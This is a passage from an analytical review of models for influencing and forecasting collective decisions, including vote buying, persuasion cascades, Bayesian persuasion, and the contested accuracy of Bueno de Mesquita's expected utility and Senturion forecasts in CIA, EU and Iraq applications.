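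Shepsle gave the best-known reply to McKelvey in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979). Legislatures divide their work among committees, give each committee a jurisdiction and restrict amendments. He showed that these rules can produce a stable result, which he called a structure-induced equilibrium, even when majority voting alone would not.

In a simple example, three members set the budgets for roads and schools, in millions. Member 1 wants 2 for roads and 8 for schools, member 2 wants 5 and 3, and member 3 wants 9 and 5. If they must vote on one budget at a time, the middle position wins each vote and they end at 5 and 5. No majority would then support changing either number alone. Members 1 and 3 would pass a package of 5.5 and 6, which is closer to what each of them wants, but the rules don't allow anyone to propose both changes at once.

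Committee rules therefore take away most of the freedom that McKelvey's theorem seems to give an agenda-setter. They also give an adviser new decisions to try to influence. A bill that affects both roads and schools has to go to some committee, and whoever assigns it may decide its fate. Members can also vote to change the rules, although they would presumably be more suspicious of that than of a change in the order of business.

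### Paying for votes when a rival can answer

An adviser may have something to trade for support, such as money, an amendment or help with a campaign. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) showed that winning over more than a bare majority often requires giving away less in total than winning over only a bare majority.

Suppose five members don't care whether a proposal passes, and three votes decide it. The buyer makes its offers, and then a rival who would pay up to 6 to defeat the proposal makes its own.

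| Members the buyer pays | Members the rival must win back | Offer to each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 18 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |

A buyer needs three votes on a committee of five, and a rival has 6 to spend on winning members back. If the buyer pays only three members, it loses if any one of them defects, so it must offer each of them 6, for a total of 18. If it pays all five, the rival has to win back three, so offers of 2 each are enough, for a total of 10. Paying everyone is cheapest. The offers must also be equal, because the rival would target the members who were paid least.

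These totals depend on the rival not attacking when defeating the proposal would cost it the full 6, since it would gain nothing. If it attacked anyway, and members took the later of two equal offers, the buyer would have to pay slightly more. In whole units, the totals would be 21, 15 and 13, so paying all five members would still be cheapest.

The members' own views matter more. Suppose each member dislikes the proposal and wants an extra 3 before voting for it. Paying three, four or five members then costs 27, 24 or 25, so paying four is cheapest. If the extra payment is above 6, a bare majority is cheapest. The exact conditions are easy to get wrong. In *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, Banks (2000) found a mistake in Groseclose and Snyder's condition for bare majorities. Groseclose and Snyder acknowledged it in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000)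 and repaired the result by assuming that the winning buyer does not pay every member of its coalition.

The argument depends on the rival moving last. If the buyer could move last, or had no rival, it could win three indifferent members with token payments. Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, report the objection that nothing stops both sides from approaching members at the same time. They tested both sequential and simultaneous offers with students in Zurich, who played the rival buyers while a computer cast the members' votes.

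In one version, with three nearly indifferent members and a rival who valued victory at 2, the first buyer should in theory have paid all three members a total of 5. The students paid 2.66 members on average and offered 6.5 in total. When the members were more reluctant, the first buyer should have paid two, and the students paid 2.07 on average. The students changed the size of the coalition in the right direction, but they won 83% of the first kind of game and 74% of the second, when correct play would have won every time. In a harder game with seven members, the first buyer could have secured a prize worth 300 for 238, yet about a third of the students offered nothing.

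When both sides moved at the same time, students still paid a larger number of members if the members were less reluctant, though the theory's predictions were less accurate overall. Because a computer did the voting, the experiment tested only the buyers, not whether real members would accept such offers or vote as agreed.

Even without a rival, a buyer may also need an oversized coalition because it doesn't know what the members want. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) studies a committee whose members privately know how much they would dislike the proposal. If the members vote simultaneously, a buyer who wants to be sure of passing the proposal must pay at least 50% more members than the number of votes required, so a proposal that needs ten votes takes at least fifteen payments. A good map of interests could be worth a lot of money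 to this buyer, and it would also show whom to pay the most. According to *On Buying Legislatures* (Snyder, 1991), the largest payments should go to members slightly opposed to the change, because supporters need no payment and strong opponents cost too much.

### Convincing one member to convince another

Persuasion can be cheaper than payment if the adviser picks the right person to persuade. *Consensus Building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) models a sponsor who holds a detailed report on a project and decides which committee members get to see it. A member who makes the effort to read the report learns for certain whether they would gain or lose from the project.

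Suppose two directors must both approve a merger. Each will either gain 10 or lose 10 from it, and reading the report takes time and effort worth 3. A director's behaviour depends on how likely she thinks she is to gain. In the formulas, G is the gain, L the loss and c the time and effort of reading.

| Her chance of gaining | Limits in the model | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | Below c/G | Rejects the merger and won't read the report |
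| 30% to 50% | From c/G to L/(G + L) | Reads the report if she gets it, otherwise rejects |
| 50% to 70% | From L/(G + L) to 1 − c/L | Approves without the report but would rather read it |
| Above 70% | Above 1 − c/L | Approves and won't read the report |

The finance director has a 40% chance of gaining from the merger and the sales director a 26% chance. Any merger that is good for sales is also good for finance. If the sales director decided alone, the merger would never pass, because she wouldn't find it worthwhile even to read about it. A 26% chance of gaining 10 is worth 2.6 to her, which is less than the effort of reading, equivalent to a loss of 3.

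The adviser gives the report to the finance director, who reads it and approves 40% of the time. Out of every 100 possible mergers, 40 are good for finance and 26 of those are also good for sales, so the finance director's approval raises the sales director's chance of gaining to 65%. The sales director now approves without reading, and the merger passes 40% of the time. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade.

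At 65%, the sales director would still prefer to read the report before voting, but the adviser has no reason to give it to her because a second reading can only lose her vote. In 14 of the 40 cases where the merger passes, she has approved a merger that harms her.

The cascade fails if the finance director is too keen on the merger. With an 80% chance of gaining, she would approve it without reading the report. The sales director would learn nothing from her approval, so the merger would never pass. Caillaud and Tirole write that "too strong a support is no useful support". An adviser who only looked for the most supportive director would make this mistake. The cascade also fails if the directors' interests are unrelated, and it backfires if they are opposed, since a merger that the finance director likes would then be bad for the sales director.

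In larger committees, the person to approach can differ from the person whose vote decides the matter. If the members can be ranked from most to least favourable, as finance and sales can, the adviser should approach the most favourable member who will still read the report and whose approval would sway the deciding voter. A model built only on position, salience and clout would not identify that member because it does not measure whose judgment the others trust.

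Secrecy can improve the odds further. Suppose two directors each have a 40% chance of gaining from the merger, which rises to 80% if the other one gains. An ordinary cascade passes the merger 40% of the time. Suppose the adviser instead draws lots in secret, with a 31.25% chance that only the first director gets the report, the same chance that only the second does, and otherwise neither. A director without the report can't tell whether her colleague has read it, but the chance that she has is just high enough to make approval worthwhile. The merger then passes 62.5% of the time, including some cases where neither director has read the report.

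The adviser has not lied, and both directors may know the odds. But Caillaud and Tirole acknowledge that the plan fails if the directors ask each other before the vote whether they have seen the report.

### Choosing what everybody learns

In *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016), a politician commissions a study and controls only what it investigates. All the voters see the same truthful result, so openness among the members does not protect them against this method.

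Their smallest example can be applied to a council with three districts. The mayor wants to build a depot that will bring one district a gain of 1.1 and each of the other two a loss of 1. Nobody knows yet which district will gain, and all three are equally likely. Each member's district would therefore lose 0.3 on average, so all three would vote against the depot. A study that identified the winning district would not help the mayor, since the other two members would outvote that district's member.

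So the mayor orders a study that rules out only one of the losing districts. If it rules out the third, the first two members each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, which is worth +0.05 on average, so they vote in favour and the depot passes. Whichever district the study rules out, the other two members form a majority in the same way, so the mayor always gets the depot. All three members are worse off on average than they would be without the study.

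The trick depends on the size of the gain. If the gain were 0.9 instead of 1.1, an even chance would be worth −0.05 and the trick would fail. It would also fail if the members could investigate for themselves, which the model does not allow. Under a unanimity rule it would fail because the member whose district the study had ruled out would veto the depot.

Alonso and Câmara prove that, under simple majority rule, such influence never leaves a majority better off than they would be with no study. It can even harm voters who would all agree if they knew the full facts. A unanimity rule ensures that no voter loses on average, though it may block good proposals. Voters could promise to reject any proposal that comes without a complete study, but that promise is hard to keep because a majority may want to approve once a fairly informative study is out.

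A politician who can't commission a study can get the same result by choosing an endorser and showing them the facts in private. The ideal endorser is less biased towards the proposal than the politician but more biased than the voters.

### Whether computation is a barrier

Some of these plans require searching through many possibilities, and computer scientists have asked whether the difficulty of that search could protect a vote. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick began this work around 1990. They studied manipulation by voters, as well as election control, which means changing the winner by adding or removing candidates or voters. Later research added bribery, where somebody pays voters to change their ballots.

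Many of these problems are NP-hard, so nobody knows a method guaranteed to stay fast as the number of voters or candidates grows. In a vote where the candidate with the most votes wins, working out which voters to add is easy, but working out which extra candidates to add is NP-hard. Planning bribery in such a vote is easy unless voters differ in both the weight of their vote and their price. Shareholders differ in both, so choosing which of them to pay resembles packing a bag with items of different sizes and values.

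NP-hardness protects small bodies such as boards and committees very little, because it concerns the worst cases as the numbers grow. Ten countries can form only 1,024 coalitions, and twenty directors about a million, which an ordinary laptop can check in seconds. Ten options can be put to a vote in about 3.6 million orders. Even in a legislature with hundreds of members, the typical case is often much easier than the worst one. If votes and prices are modest whole numbers, a standard method finds the cheapest set of members without trying every combination.

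Calculating what an opponent will do can be harder than counting coalitions. Fehrler and Schneider could not solve their game for seven members when both buyers moved at once. Even with modest budgets, one side alone had about ten million possible strategies. They could solve it for three members, but one version had 56 equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing its own. A faster computer would not show which of the 56 the opponent had in mind, though an adviser may not need an exact solution to make a useful offer.

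### Opponents and actors who know about the map

Most of these results assume that one person steers and the others respond. Opponents with the same information can undo much of the steering. In the car case, four extra points of Greek salience would cancel the five that France gained and bring the median back to seven years. In the five-member example, a buyer who needs only token payments without a rival must spend 10 against a rival who values victory at 6, so the buyer should give up unless winning is worth at least two thirds more to it than to the rival. Caillaud and Tirole leave competition between sponsors as an open question, so there is no comparable figure for persuasion cascades.

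Actors may also misreport what they want once they know someone is scoring them. If France expected the ministers to settle on the weighted mean, it could demand 13 years instead of ten and move the result from 7.39 to 7.82. The same exaggeration would gain nothing under the median, because France is already on the high side and moving further out doesn't change which side has the majority. However, the median is very sensitive to a country pretending to care more than it does, while the mean is less so.

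Offers give members a reason to lie about their views. If the largest payments go to members who are slightly opposed, a supporter who would have voted yes for nothing should pretend to have doubts. Persuasion also gives members a reason to understate their support. In the merger example, the finance director does the reading and gains 1.0 on average, while the sales director, who is less favourable, gains 1.2 without reading anything. Caillaud and Tirole conclude that a sponsor who doesn't already know how favourable the members are can't rely on them to reveal it.

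## How accurate the forecasts were when tested

The best-known accuracy figure for the expected utility model comes from the CIA, where its forecasts were reportedly right about 90% of the time in more than 1,700 cases. Bueno de Mesquita attributes the figure to evaluations by Stanley Feder, who worked for twenty years as a political analyst at the CIA and the National Intelligence Council. Feder wrote about them in *FACTIONS and Policon* (1995) and *Forecasting for Policy Making in the Post-Cold War Period* (2002). The model did much worse in a later, more open test that academic researchers ran on European Union decisions.

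### What the CIA counted as correct

In the 2007 profile that the Hoover Institution published, Feder said the agency tested the model on "scores of issues", making each forecast before the event. That is far fewer than 1,700, which may include every use of the model, whether or not anyone checked the result. Bueno de Mesquita doesn't explain the difference.

Feder said a forecast hit the target if it pointed in the right direction and hit the bull's-eye if it was exactly right. The 90% figure counts forecasts that hit the target. The model hit the bull's-eye about 60% of the time, and the experts who supplied its inputs did so half as often.

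It is unclear how close a forecast had to be to count as accurate. Bueno de Mesquita concedes that the meaning of the 90% figure is "not as clear as I would like", because most of the evaluations don't explain how they measured accuracy. In the car emissions case, the countries agreed on a delay of 8.833 years. A forecast of eight years would be right if the question was whether the delay would be longer than seven years, but wrong if the forecast had to be within six months of the result.

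A single hit rate also hides differences between types of question. *Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) lists 18 of the CIA's questions, including how fully France would take part in the American missile defence programme, what crude oil would cost and whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. A forecast of the oil price can be wrong by a few cents or many dollars, while a coin toss has an even chance of correctly predicting whether a coup succeeds. Many of the answers are also hard to check because the CIA had not declassified the years in which it asked the questions.

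Feder also said that the agency's ordinary analyses were vague even when they were right. The model could therefore have scored more bull's-eyes partly because it always gave a number, while an analyst who writes that France will probably take some part in the programme can't be exactly right. To compare their skill, the agency would have needed answers from both on the same scale.

The profile also quotes an evaluation of 21 European Community decisions, in which the probability that the predicted outcome occurred was 97%. This figure presumably measures how close the forecasts were. It can't be the share of forecasts that were correct, since 20 out of 21 is 95% and 21 out of 21 is 100%.

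### Kesten Green and the experts' own record

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, pointed out in 2002 that the experts in Feder's study were also right about 90% of the time. If so, the agency could have asked them what would happen and skipped the model.

Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had left out the bull's-eyes, and that the model was right whenever it disagreed with the experts in the cases Feder examined. This is hard to reconcile with Green's figure unless the disagreements were mostly about detail. If the model had been right in every disagreement about the general direction, its hit rate would have exceeded the experts' by the share of cases in which they disagreed. Both rates were about 90%, so they can't have disagreed about the direction often. The CIA results therefore suggest that the model made forecasts more precise, but give little reason to think that it often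 corrected experts who were badly wrong.

Green also tested game theorists, though not with Bueno de Mesquita's software. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002), 21 game theorists read disguised descriptions of six real conflicts and predicted what the parties decided. They were right 37% of the time, compared with 28% for people who relied on their own judgement. Other participants role-played the people in the disputes, and their decisions matched the real ones 64% of the time.

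*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) tested forecasts of eight conflicts. It kept five of the original six and added three of types that game theorists had recommended, because some of them might have objected to the original choice. Across the eight, the game theorists and the students who used their own judgement were both right 31% of the time, compared with 28% for picking at random from the list of possible decisions. More experienced game theorists were no more accurate than less experienced ones. Student role-players were right 62% of the time and did better than the game theorists on every conflict. The game theorists got none of seven forecasts right on a telephone company takeover, but six of eight on a water dispute between Iraq and Syria.

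These experiments provide little evidence about the expected utility model, which relies on detailed scores from people who know the dispute. Green's game theorists had only a short description and could use any method. The results do show that training in game theory isn't enough to produce good forecasts, so any advantage of the software must come from its inputs or its particular rules.

### Philip Tetlock's objections

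The psychologist Philip Tetlock reviewed Bueno de Mesquita's book in 2009 in *Reading tarot on K Street*. He thought Bueno de Mesquita's record impressive and praised him for keeping score at all, but he argued that a 90% hit rate means nothing without a baseline. A weather forecaster in Phoenix, for example, can be right 90% of the time by never predicting rain. Tetlock called for independent, objective rules for scoring forecasts.

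A hit rate also leaves out false alarms. Suppose ten of 100 governments fall in a given year. Someone who predicts that all 100 will fall catches every collapse but raises 90 false alarms. Someone who predicts that none will fall is right 90% of the time but misses all ten collapses. To judge a forecaster, a reader also needs to know how often the event happened and how often the forecaster raised a false alarm.

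Bueno de Mesquita replied that nobody would confuse the CIA's questions with forecasting whether it will rain in Phoenix, which is easy because the city is so dry. He also pointed to hundreds of forecasts that he and others had published in peer-reviewed journals and books, generally before the outcomes were known. The list of CIA questions shows that the subjects were important and often controversial, but a controversial question can still have a likely answer. The list doesn't include a simple rival forecast for each question, so it doesn't provide the missing baseline.

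In a separate test, he used his newer model to predict how democratic about 100 countries would be. He gave it data from 1980 and ran it forward to 2008, with one round of bargaining for each year. He compared its predictions with a rival forecast that every country would stay as it had been in 1980. The table gives the average error in points on a scale from 0 (most autocratic) to 100 (most democratic).

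| Years | Bueno de Mesquita's newer model | No change since 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–1990 | 16 | 8 |
| 1991–2000 | 20 | 26 |
| 2001–2008 | 19 | 29 |

For the first ten years, assuming no change gave half the model's error. Bueno de Mesquita says the model predicted changes early and that events matched its forecasts after the Cold War. In the same test, the model predicted change in 76 of 98 countries, and 70 of those 76 changed. It wrongly predicted change in six of the 26 countries that didn't change, a false-alarm rate of 23%, and missed two of the 72 that did.

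The test is a reasonable answer to Tetlock on false alarms, but it dates from around 2010, when it was well known that many countries had become more democratic after 1989. Predicting change in every country would have been right for 73% of them, compared with 92% for the model. A rule predicting that every country would slowly become more democratic might have done better still, but it wasn't tested.

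Tetlock's last objection was that the model may do no better than an average of the experts. If five experts had forecast delays of 7, 8, 8, 9 and 11 years for the car standard, their average of 8.6 would be closer to the actual delay of 8.833 years than four of the five forecasts, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. A model could therefore do better than 80% of the individual experts and still be no more accurate than their average, which takes a few seconds to calculate.

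Doing better than a typical expert is also a low bar. In *About this Issue* (Cato Unbound, 2011), the journalist Dan Gardner and Tetlock describe Tetlock's study of some 280 experts who made about 28,000 predictions. On average, the experts were slightly more accurate than random guesses and slightly less accurate than simple rules that predicted more of the same.

Bueno de Mesquita answered Tetlock's averaging objection with the European Union tests, which compare the model's forecasts with an average of the governments' positions. But Tetlock had meant an average of the experts' own predictions. Bueno de Mesquita usually can't calculate that average because he asks experts only for the scores, not for what they think will happen, as he explains in Cato Unbound's *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* (2011). Also asking for their predictions in each interview would make the comparison possible.

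In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Gardner and Tetlock proposed a contest under a neutral arbiter, such as IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, which was about to run a forecasting tournament. The arbiter would set the scoring rules beforehand, publish all the data and compare the model with the average forecast of the same experts. They also wanted to test the parts of the method separately to see which added value.

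In *IARPA and Open Testing Methods* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Bueno de Mesquita welcomed the contest and said he had already sent Tetlock dozens of his students' forecasts. He doubted that testing the parts of a game-theory model separately would reveal much, because they interact. That seems true of the bargaining rules, but anyone can compare the full program with a simple average of its inputs, which is how the European test worked.

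The economist Robin Hanson argued in Cato Unbound's *Forecasting Tournaments Should Cast a Wider Net* (2011) that a record of published forecasts isn't a fair contest, since rivals would have to know in advance which topics to forecast and when. He also thought that patrons of this kind of research have little interest in funding large competitions. Bueno de Mesquita replied in Cato Unbound's *The Tests Are Underway* (2011) that academics could use his software for free and run the comparison themselves.

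### The European Union test

*The European Union Decides* (2006), edited by Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman, Christopher Achen and Thomas König, is the most thorough open comparison. Its contributors applied many models to the same 162 issues, using experts' scores for what each participant wanted and how much it cared. Bueno de Mesquita later ran his 2011 model on the same issues, and Schneider and colleagues tested versions of the Nash bargaining solution on them.

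Each error below is the distance between forecast and outcome on a scale from 0 to 100. A few very large misses can raise the mean error substantially but hardly affect the median. Bueno de Mesquita's figures in this table are based on equal clout for all participants.

| Method | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility model | 30.2 | 20.5 |
| Weighted median of opening positions | 28.2 | 20.0 |
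| Bueno de Mesquita's 2011 model | 22.8 | 12.7 |
| Weighted mean of opening positions | 22.5 | 14.4 |
| Nash bargaining with salience | 19.5 | Not reported |

If four years is 0 on the car scale and ten years is 100, an error of 22.5 points equals about 16 months. The weighted mean missed the actual car agreement by 24 points, so that case was fairly typical.

None of these errors is small. If the outcomes were spread evenly along the scale, someone who knew nothing and always answered 50 would have a mean error of 25. That guess would do worse if many outcomes fell at the ends of the scale, so the models may be more useful than this comparison suggests. Bueno de Mesquita's tables don't include this guess. He notes that three quarters of the outcomes are multiples of ten, which suggests the people who scored them used a rough scale. This would add some error to every method.

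The expected utility model starts from the weighted median and then simulates challenges, risk adjustments and concessions. On average, these steps made its forecasts slightly less accurate than the weighted median alone.

Achen concluded from the 2006 comparison that the weighted mean did as well as or better than any of the more complicated models. Since it needs the same scores and no theory of bargaining, he saw little reason to use anything else. Bueno de Mesquita accepts that this point is important, but adds that the idea of multiplying clout by salience comes from the theories behind the complex models.

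An average may do so well because errors in the experts' scores partly cancel out, whereas a small error can change the winner in a bargaining model, as with the five points of German salience. It may also help that an average tends to avoid the ends of the scale, where the largest errors are possible. A forecast of 50 can be wrong by at most 50 points, but a forecast of 0 or 100 can be wrong by 100.

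Bueno de Mesquita attributes the weaker 2006 result to EU members trading favours and rarely threatening each other, which he describes as a limit on his models in general. This explanation fits less well with the earlier successes, because the 97% figure also came from European decisions, and he writes that a 1994 comparison on European data favoured his model. A better explanation may be that the 2006 test was, as he describes it, larger and more demanding.

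Achen's conclusion also needs a qualification, because the Nash model with salience had a mean error three points lower than the weighted mean's. When Schneider and colleagues divided the issues into four groups by legislative procedure and voting rule, the Nash model had a lower mean error than both the weighted mean and the 2011 model in every group. So a theory of bargaining can improve on an average, although this one is much simpler than the expected utility model and involves no threats.

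### Issues on which the 2011 model did better

Bueno de Mesquita argued that the full set of issues was an unfair test of his new model because most of them were too cooperative and the data had no scores for resolve, so he had to give every participant a score of 50. He therefore looked separately at nine further issues for which Thomson had collected resolve scores, 37 issues with no existing EU policy to fall back on, and 111 issues that concerned new laws rather than amendments.

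Bueno de Mesquita also measured clout differently. The 2006 researchers had given members equal clout when a decision had to be unanimous and used the Shapley-Shubik index otherwise. He preferred equal clout throughout because he thought EU members treat each other more or less as equals. He reports both versions, and the choice between them matters a great deal.

| Issues | Clout scores | Mean error, 2011 model | Mean error, weighted mean |
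|---|---|---|---|
| 9 with resolve scores | Either | 8.9 | 11.8 |
| The same 9, resolve set to 50 | Equal | 22.2 | 11.8 |
| 37 with no fallback policy | Equal | 16.9 | 19.4 |
| 37 with no fallback policy | As in 2006 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| 111 on new laws | Equal | 23.4 | 23.8 |
| 111 on new laws | As in 2006 | 28.0 | 24.7 |
| All 162 | Equal | 22.8 | 22.5 |
| All 162 | As in 2006 | 25.8 | 23.7 |

The model did best on the nine issues with resolve scores. But a difference of 2.9 points over nine issues totals only 26 points, which one lucky forecast could account for. Setting resolve to 50 raised the model's total error by about 120 points, but the errors also became much more uneven, so one or two huge misses probably explain most of the increase. Resolve may well be as valuable as Bueno de Mesquita believes, but nine issues are too few to tell.

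On the 37 issues without a fallback policy, the model beat the weighted mean only when all stakeholders were given equal clout. With the 2006 scores, the two methods had the same mean error. The averages imply that, even with equal clout, the model did slightly worse than the weighted mean on the other 125 issues, with an error of about 24.5 points against 23.4. These results fit his view that the model suits competitive disputes, but he could also have found a favourable subset by chance.

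He also used a statistical procedure that picks whichever forecasts best explain the outcomes. It picked the new model for the sets of nine, 37 and 111 issues, and the weighted mean for the full set of 162. He ran it only with equal clout, so it doesn't show whether the new model's advantage would hold with the original clout scores.

Bueno de Mesquita ran all these tests on his own model, after the EU had made the decisions. He chose the model's rules of thumb himself, and he mentions experimenting with at least one assumption and finding that accuracy fell without it. An author who knows the outcomes has many chances to unknowingly make choices that improve the model's accuracy, though none of this shows that he adjusted the model to fit the data. A test by someone else on new issues, with resolve scores collected before the decisions, would be much stronger evidence.

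### Why accuracy does not show influence

A good forecasting record is only indirect evidence that a model can help steer decisions, because two models can predict them about equally well and still lead to opposite advice.

In the European results, the mean errors of the weighted mean and Schneider and colleagues' Nash model differ by only three points, yet the two models treat salience in opposite ways. The weighted mean implies that French carmakers should try to make their government care more about the emissions deadline, while the Nash model implies that they should try to make it care less.

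Successful steering can make a model look inaccurate. Suppose the model forecasts that the countries will agree on seven years, but the carmakers follow its advice and the countries agree on ten. The forecast would be off by three years, although the advice may have caused the difference. The error would be the same if the advice had no effect and the countries would have agreed on ten years anyway.

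Gardner and Tetlock explain that conditional forecasts, such as "if Germany loses interest, the delay will rise to ten years", are hard to score. The condition has to come true as the forecaster intended, and in practice something slightly different usually happens. If German ministers lose some interest and the delay stays at seven years, the forecaster can say that they didn't lose enough.

Clients' results are also weak evidence without a comparison. Bueno de Mesquita said in the 2007 profile that his firm's litigation clients got settlements that were on average 40% better than their lawyers had thought possible. The lawyers may have been too pessimistic, or clients who could afford the firm may have had stronger cases. He gave no figures for similar cases settled without the model.

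A randomised trial could separate these explanations. Researchers would collect many comparable decisions, score the actors in each, and record the model's forecast and its advice on whom to approach. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the client would follow that advice. In the other half, an experienced lobbyist with the same budget would choose the targets without seeing the model's output. Because both groups would receive lobbying, a difference in outcomes would show what the model added.

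Such a trial would have to be large. On the 162 European issues, the weighted mean's errors imply that outcomes typically fell about 34 points from the forecast. With that much scatter, researchers would need about 180 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 10 points, or about 45 in each group for a shift of 20 points. Few clients make that many comparable decisions, so laboratory committees of volunteers would be a more practical start, although volunteers would have much less at stake than a government or a board.

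Researchers could also test the models' advice without steering a real decision, by studying negotiations in which a scandal or sudden resignation distracts a minister for reasons unrelated to the issue. They would need to record beforehand what each model predicts if that country's salience falls, then check which model's predictions came closer to the outcomes over many such cases.

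## Government, development and corporate uses before language models

Because there are no trials of that kind, the evidence that stakeholder models help to change decisions comes from accounts of real projects. Most come from people who built or sold the software. The accounts cover the forecasts in detail but include very little about whether anyone followed the advice.

### Senturion in post-invasion Iraq

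The fullest account is a 2006 report from the US National Defense University, a Pentagon college for senior officers and officials. In it, Mark Abdollahian and three colleagues describe three studies that used Senturion, and write that analysts briefed senior officials on each study well before the events. Abdollahian was chief operating officer of Sentia Group, the company behind the software, and his co-author Brian Efird was an executive vice president there.

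The first study, the university's own test of the software, began in November 2002, four months before the US-led invasion of Iraq. Experts from the Brookings Institution, the RAND Corporation and one of the university's institutes supplied data on everyone who could affect Iraq's stability. The analysts reran the program over the next year and a half, for example after US forces killed Saddam Hussein's sons and captured Saddam. Each run started from the positions that the previous run had predicted, so an early mistake could carry through to later forecasts.

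The program predicted that Saddam's regime would fall quickly, but that his trained security forces would lead a long and violent resistance and that capturing him would not calm the country. It also predicted that Moqtada al-Sadr, a Shiite cleric, would openly oppose the Americans by early 2004, and that Ahmed Chalabi, a former exile whom Washington sponsored, would not remain an ally. These forecasts look good in hindsight. Al-Sadr's militia rose against the coalition in April 2004, and the insurgency went on for years after Saddam's capture.

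The timing of some forecasts is harder to establish. Abdollahian and colleagues write that they predicted cooperation between Sunni and Shiite opponents months before the invasion, but they base their forecast of worsening violence on the situation in April 2003, after Baghdad had fallen. They also say that power was transferred to an Iraqi government in June 2003, a year before it happened.

The program overestimated how willing European governments would be to support US-led operations. Abdollahian and colleagues blame the inputs, because the analysts had entered France and Germany as single actors, which left out the domestic politics that constrained their leaders. They may well be right, but a forecaster can explain almost any miss this way afterwards, and choosing the actors is part of the method.

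According to the report, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Office of the Secretary of Defense judged the test a success. The agency set out these assessments in a February 2005 document with "business case" in its title, so the writers may have been seeking money for further work.

### Advice on the Iraqi election

The second study covered the Iraqi election of 30 January 2005. Experts from the intelligence agencies and the Washington Institute for Near East Policy supplied the data a month before the vote. Abdollahian and colleagues later compared nine forecasts with newspaper reports:

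| Forecast | Outcome they recorded |
|---|---|
| Insurgents keep up their attacks | Attacks continued |
| Secular Shiites and followers of the cleric Ali al-Sistani take part | They voted in large numbers |
| Al-Sadr's followers stay undecided | They neither boycotted nor endorsed the vote |
| Secular Sunnis and tribal elders stay neutral | Sunnis disproportionately stayed at home |
| Kurds strongly support the vote | Kurds turned out in large numbers |
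| Tension between Kurds and Shiites stays high | It appeared to stay high |
| Foreign insurgents fail to undermine support | The election went ahead with high Shiite turnout |
| The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund pull back | Unclear |
| France, Germany and Russia become more supportive | France and Germany praised the vote; Russia's response was ambiguous |

At least five of the nine forecasts predicted that people would keep doing what they were already doing. Only the last two clearly predicted a change, and of those, one had an unclear result and the other was right about two countries out of three. The table also counts Sunnis as neutral if they stayed at home, which many readers would call a boycott. A rule of always predicting "no change" would have scored about as well as these forecasts, which is Tetlock's problem of rain in Phoenix again. The forecasts may still have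 been useful to officials who expected something else.

The analysts also used the program for steering, by looking for ways to raise support for the election. In one plan for the Sunni tribes, the interim prime minister, Iyad Allawi, would first offer young tribesmen a modest payment to stay neutral, while US messaging tried to change their opinions. He would ask the elders for active support only after that. In the simulation, the elders were weakly committed to opposing the vote and would follow the mood of the young men rather than split the tribe.

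The analysts also suggested that Allawi, with US backing, appeal directly to the rank and file of the old regime, since its senior members would not respond. They also tested larger coalition forces. A 25% increase won over neutral Iraqis, and a 50% increase won over some opponents too, but an increase of 75–100% gained less support than the 50% increase. Abdollahian and colleagues don't explain why more troops would eventually help less. With a month to go, even the smaller increases were probably not feasible.

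Other runs simulated assassinations by removing people from the map. Removing al-Sistani, al-Sadr or Allawi did not change support for the election. Al-Sistani's death would have mattered more a year earlier, when he was still neutral, which helped keep the peace.

The program also estimates what each actor believes about the others, and Abdollahian and colleagues suggest that a client could "exploit the limits of perception". They thought that insurgents from the old regime underestimated their own influence. By attacking only coalition forces, the insurgents could have made neutral Iraqis feel safer and won their support. An opponent could use the same output to spot such a mistake and keep quiet, which deceives nobody, or to plant false reports that prolong it, which is manipulation.

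Abdollahian and colleagues discuss all these plans hypothetically and do not report that anyone tried them. The United States did later pay Sunni fighters. In his Carnegie Council talk, Bueno de Mesquita described a programme that paid 60,000 to 70,000 former insurgents ten dollars a day, when the average income in Iraq was about six. Nothing in either account links these payments to the earlier simulation, and occupying armies have long bought off local fighters without software.

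### The succession to Yasser Arafat

The Defense Intelligence Agency was the client for the third study, on who would lead the Palestinians after Yasser Arafat. The program predicted that Mahmoud Abbas (Abu Mazen) would win over his rivals within Fatah, the largest Palestinian party, by sharing power with some of them. Fatah's central committee and two of the rivals named in the forecast endorsed Abbas in November 2004, and he won the presidential election in January 2005.

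Abdollahian and colleagues say experts supplied the data on 2 November 2004, "immediately following Arafat's death", but Arafat died on 11 November. If the date they give is right, the experts scored the actors while he was still alive in a French hospital, and the forecast is more impressive than Abdollahian and colleagues suggest. Otherwise, some of the manoeuvring may already have been over.

They call the predictions "uniformly accurate", which is too generous. The main risk in the simulation was that Marwan Barghouti, a popular Fatah leader in an Israeli prison, would join forces with militants against Abbas. The program predicted that he would not oppose Abbas. Barghouti endorsed Abbas on 26 November, entered the race against him on 1 December and withdrew on 12 December, so the forecast was right in the end but wrong for eleven days.

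Hamas, the Islamist movement, is a bigger problem for the forecast. In the simulation, it switched to backing Abbas in the third round, and after eight rounds, which the analysts equated with 10 to 14 weeks, every actor supported his coalition. In reality, Hamas boycotted the presidential election. The table of outcomes has no separate row for Hamas. A defender could reply that the forecast also included Hamas softening its opposition, but that prediction is vaguer and so harder to refute.

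After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, the Pentagon hired Bueno de Mesquita to forecast whether al-Qaeda would attack the United States before the November election. According to a profile published by the Hoover Institution, he said there would be no attack and that the group's second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, would reappear around Thanksgiving. Both forecasts came true. Someone with no model could have made the first by assuming that a rare event wouldn't happen. The second is much more specific, but judging it requires knowing how often al-Zawahiri released recordings.

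### The World Bank as forecaster and lender

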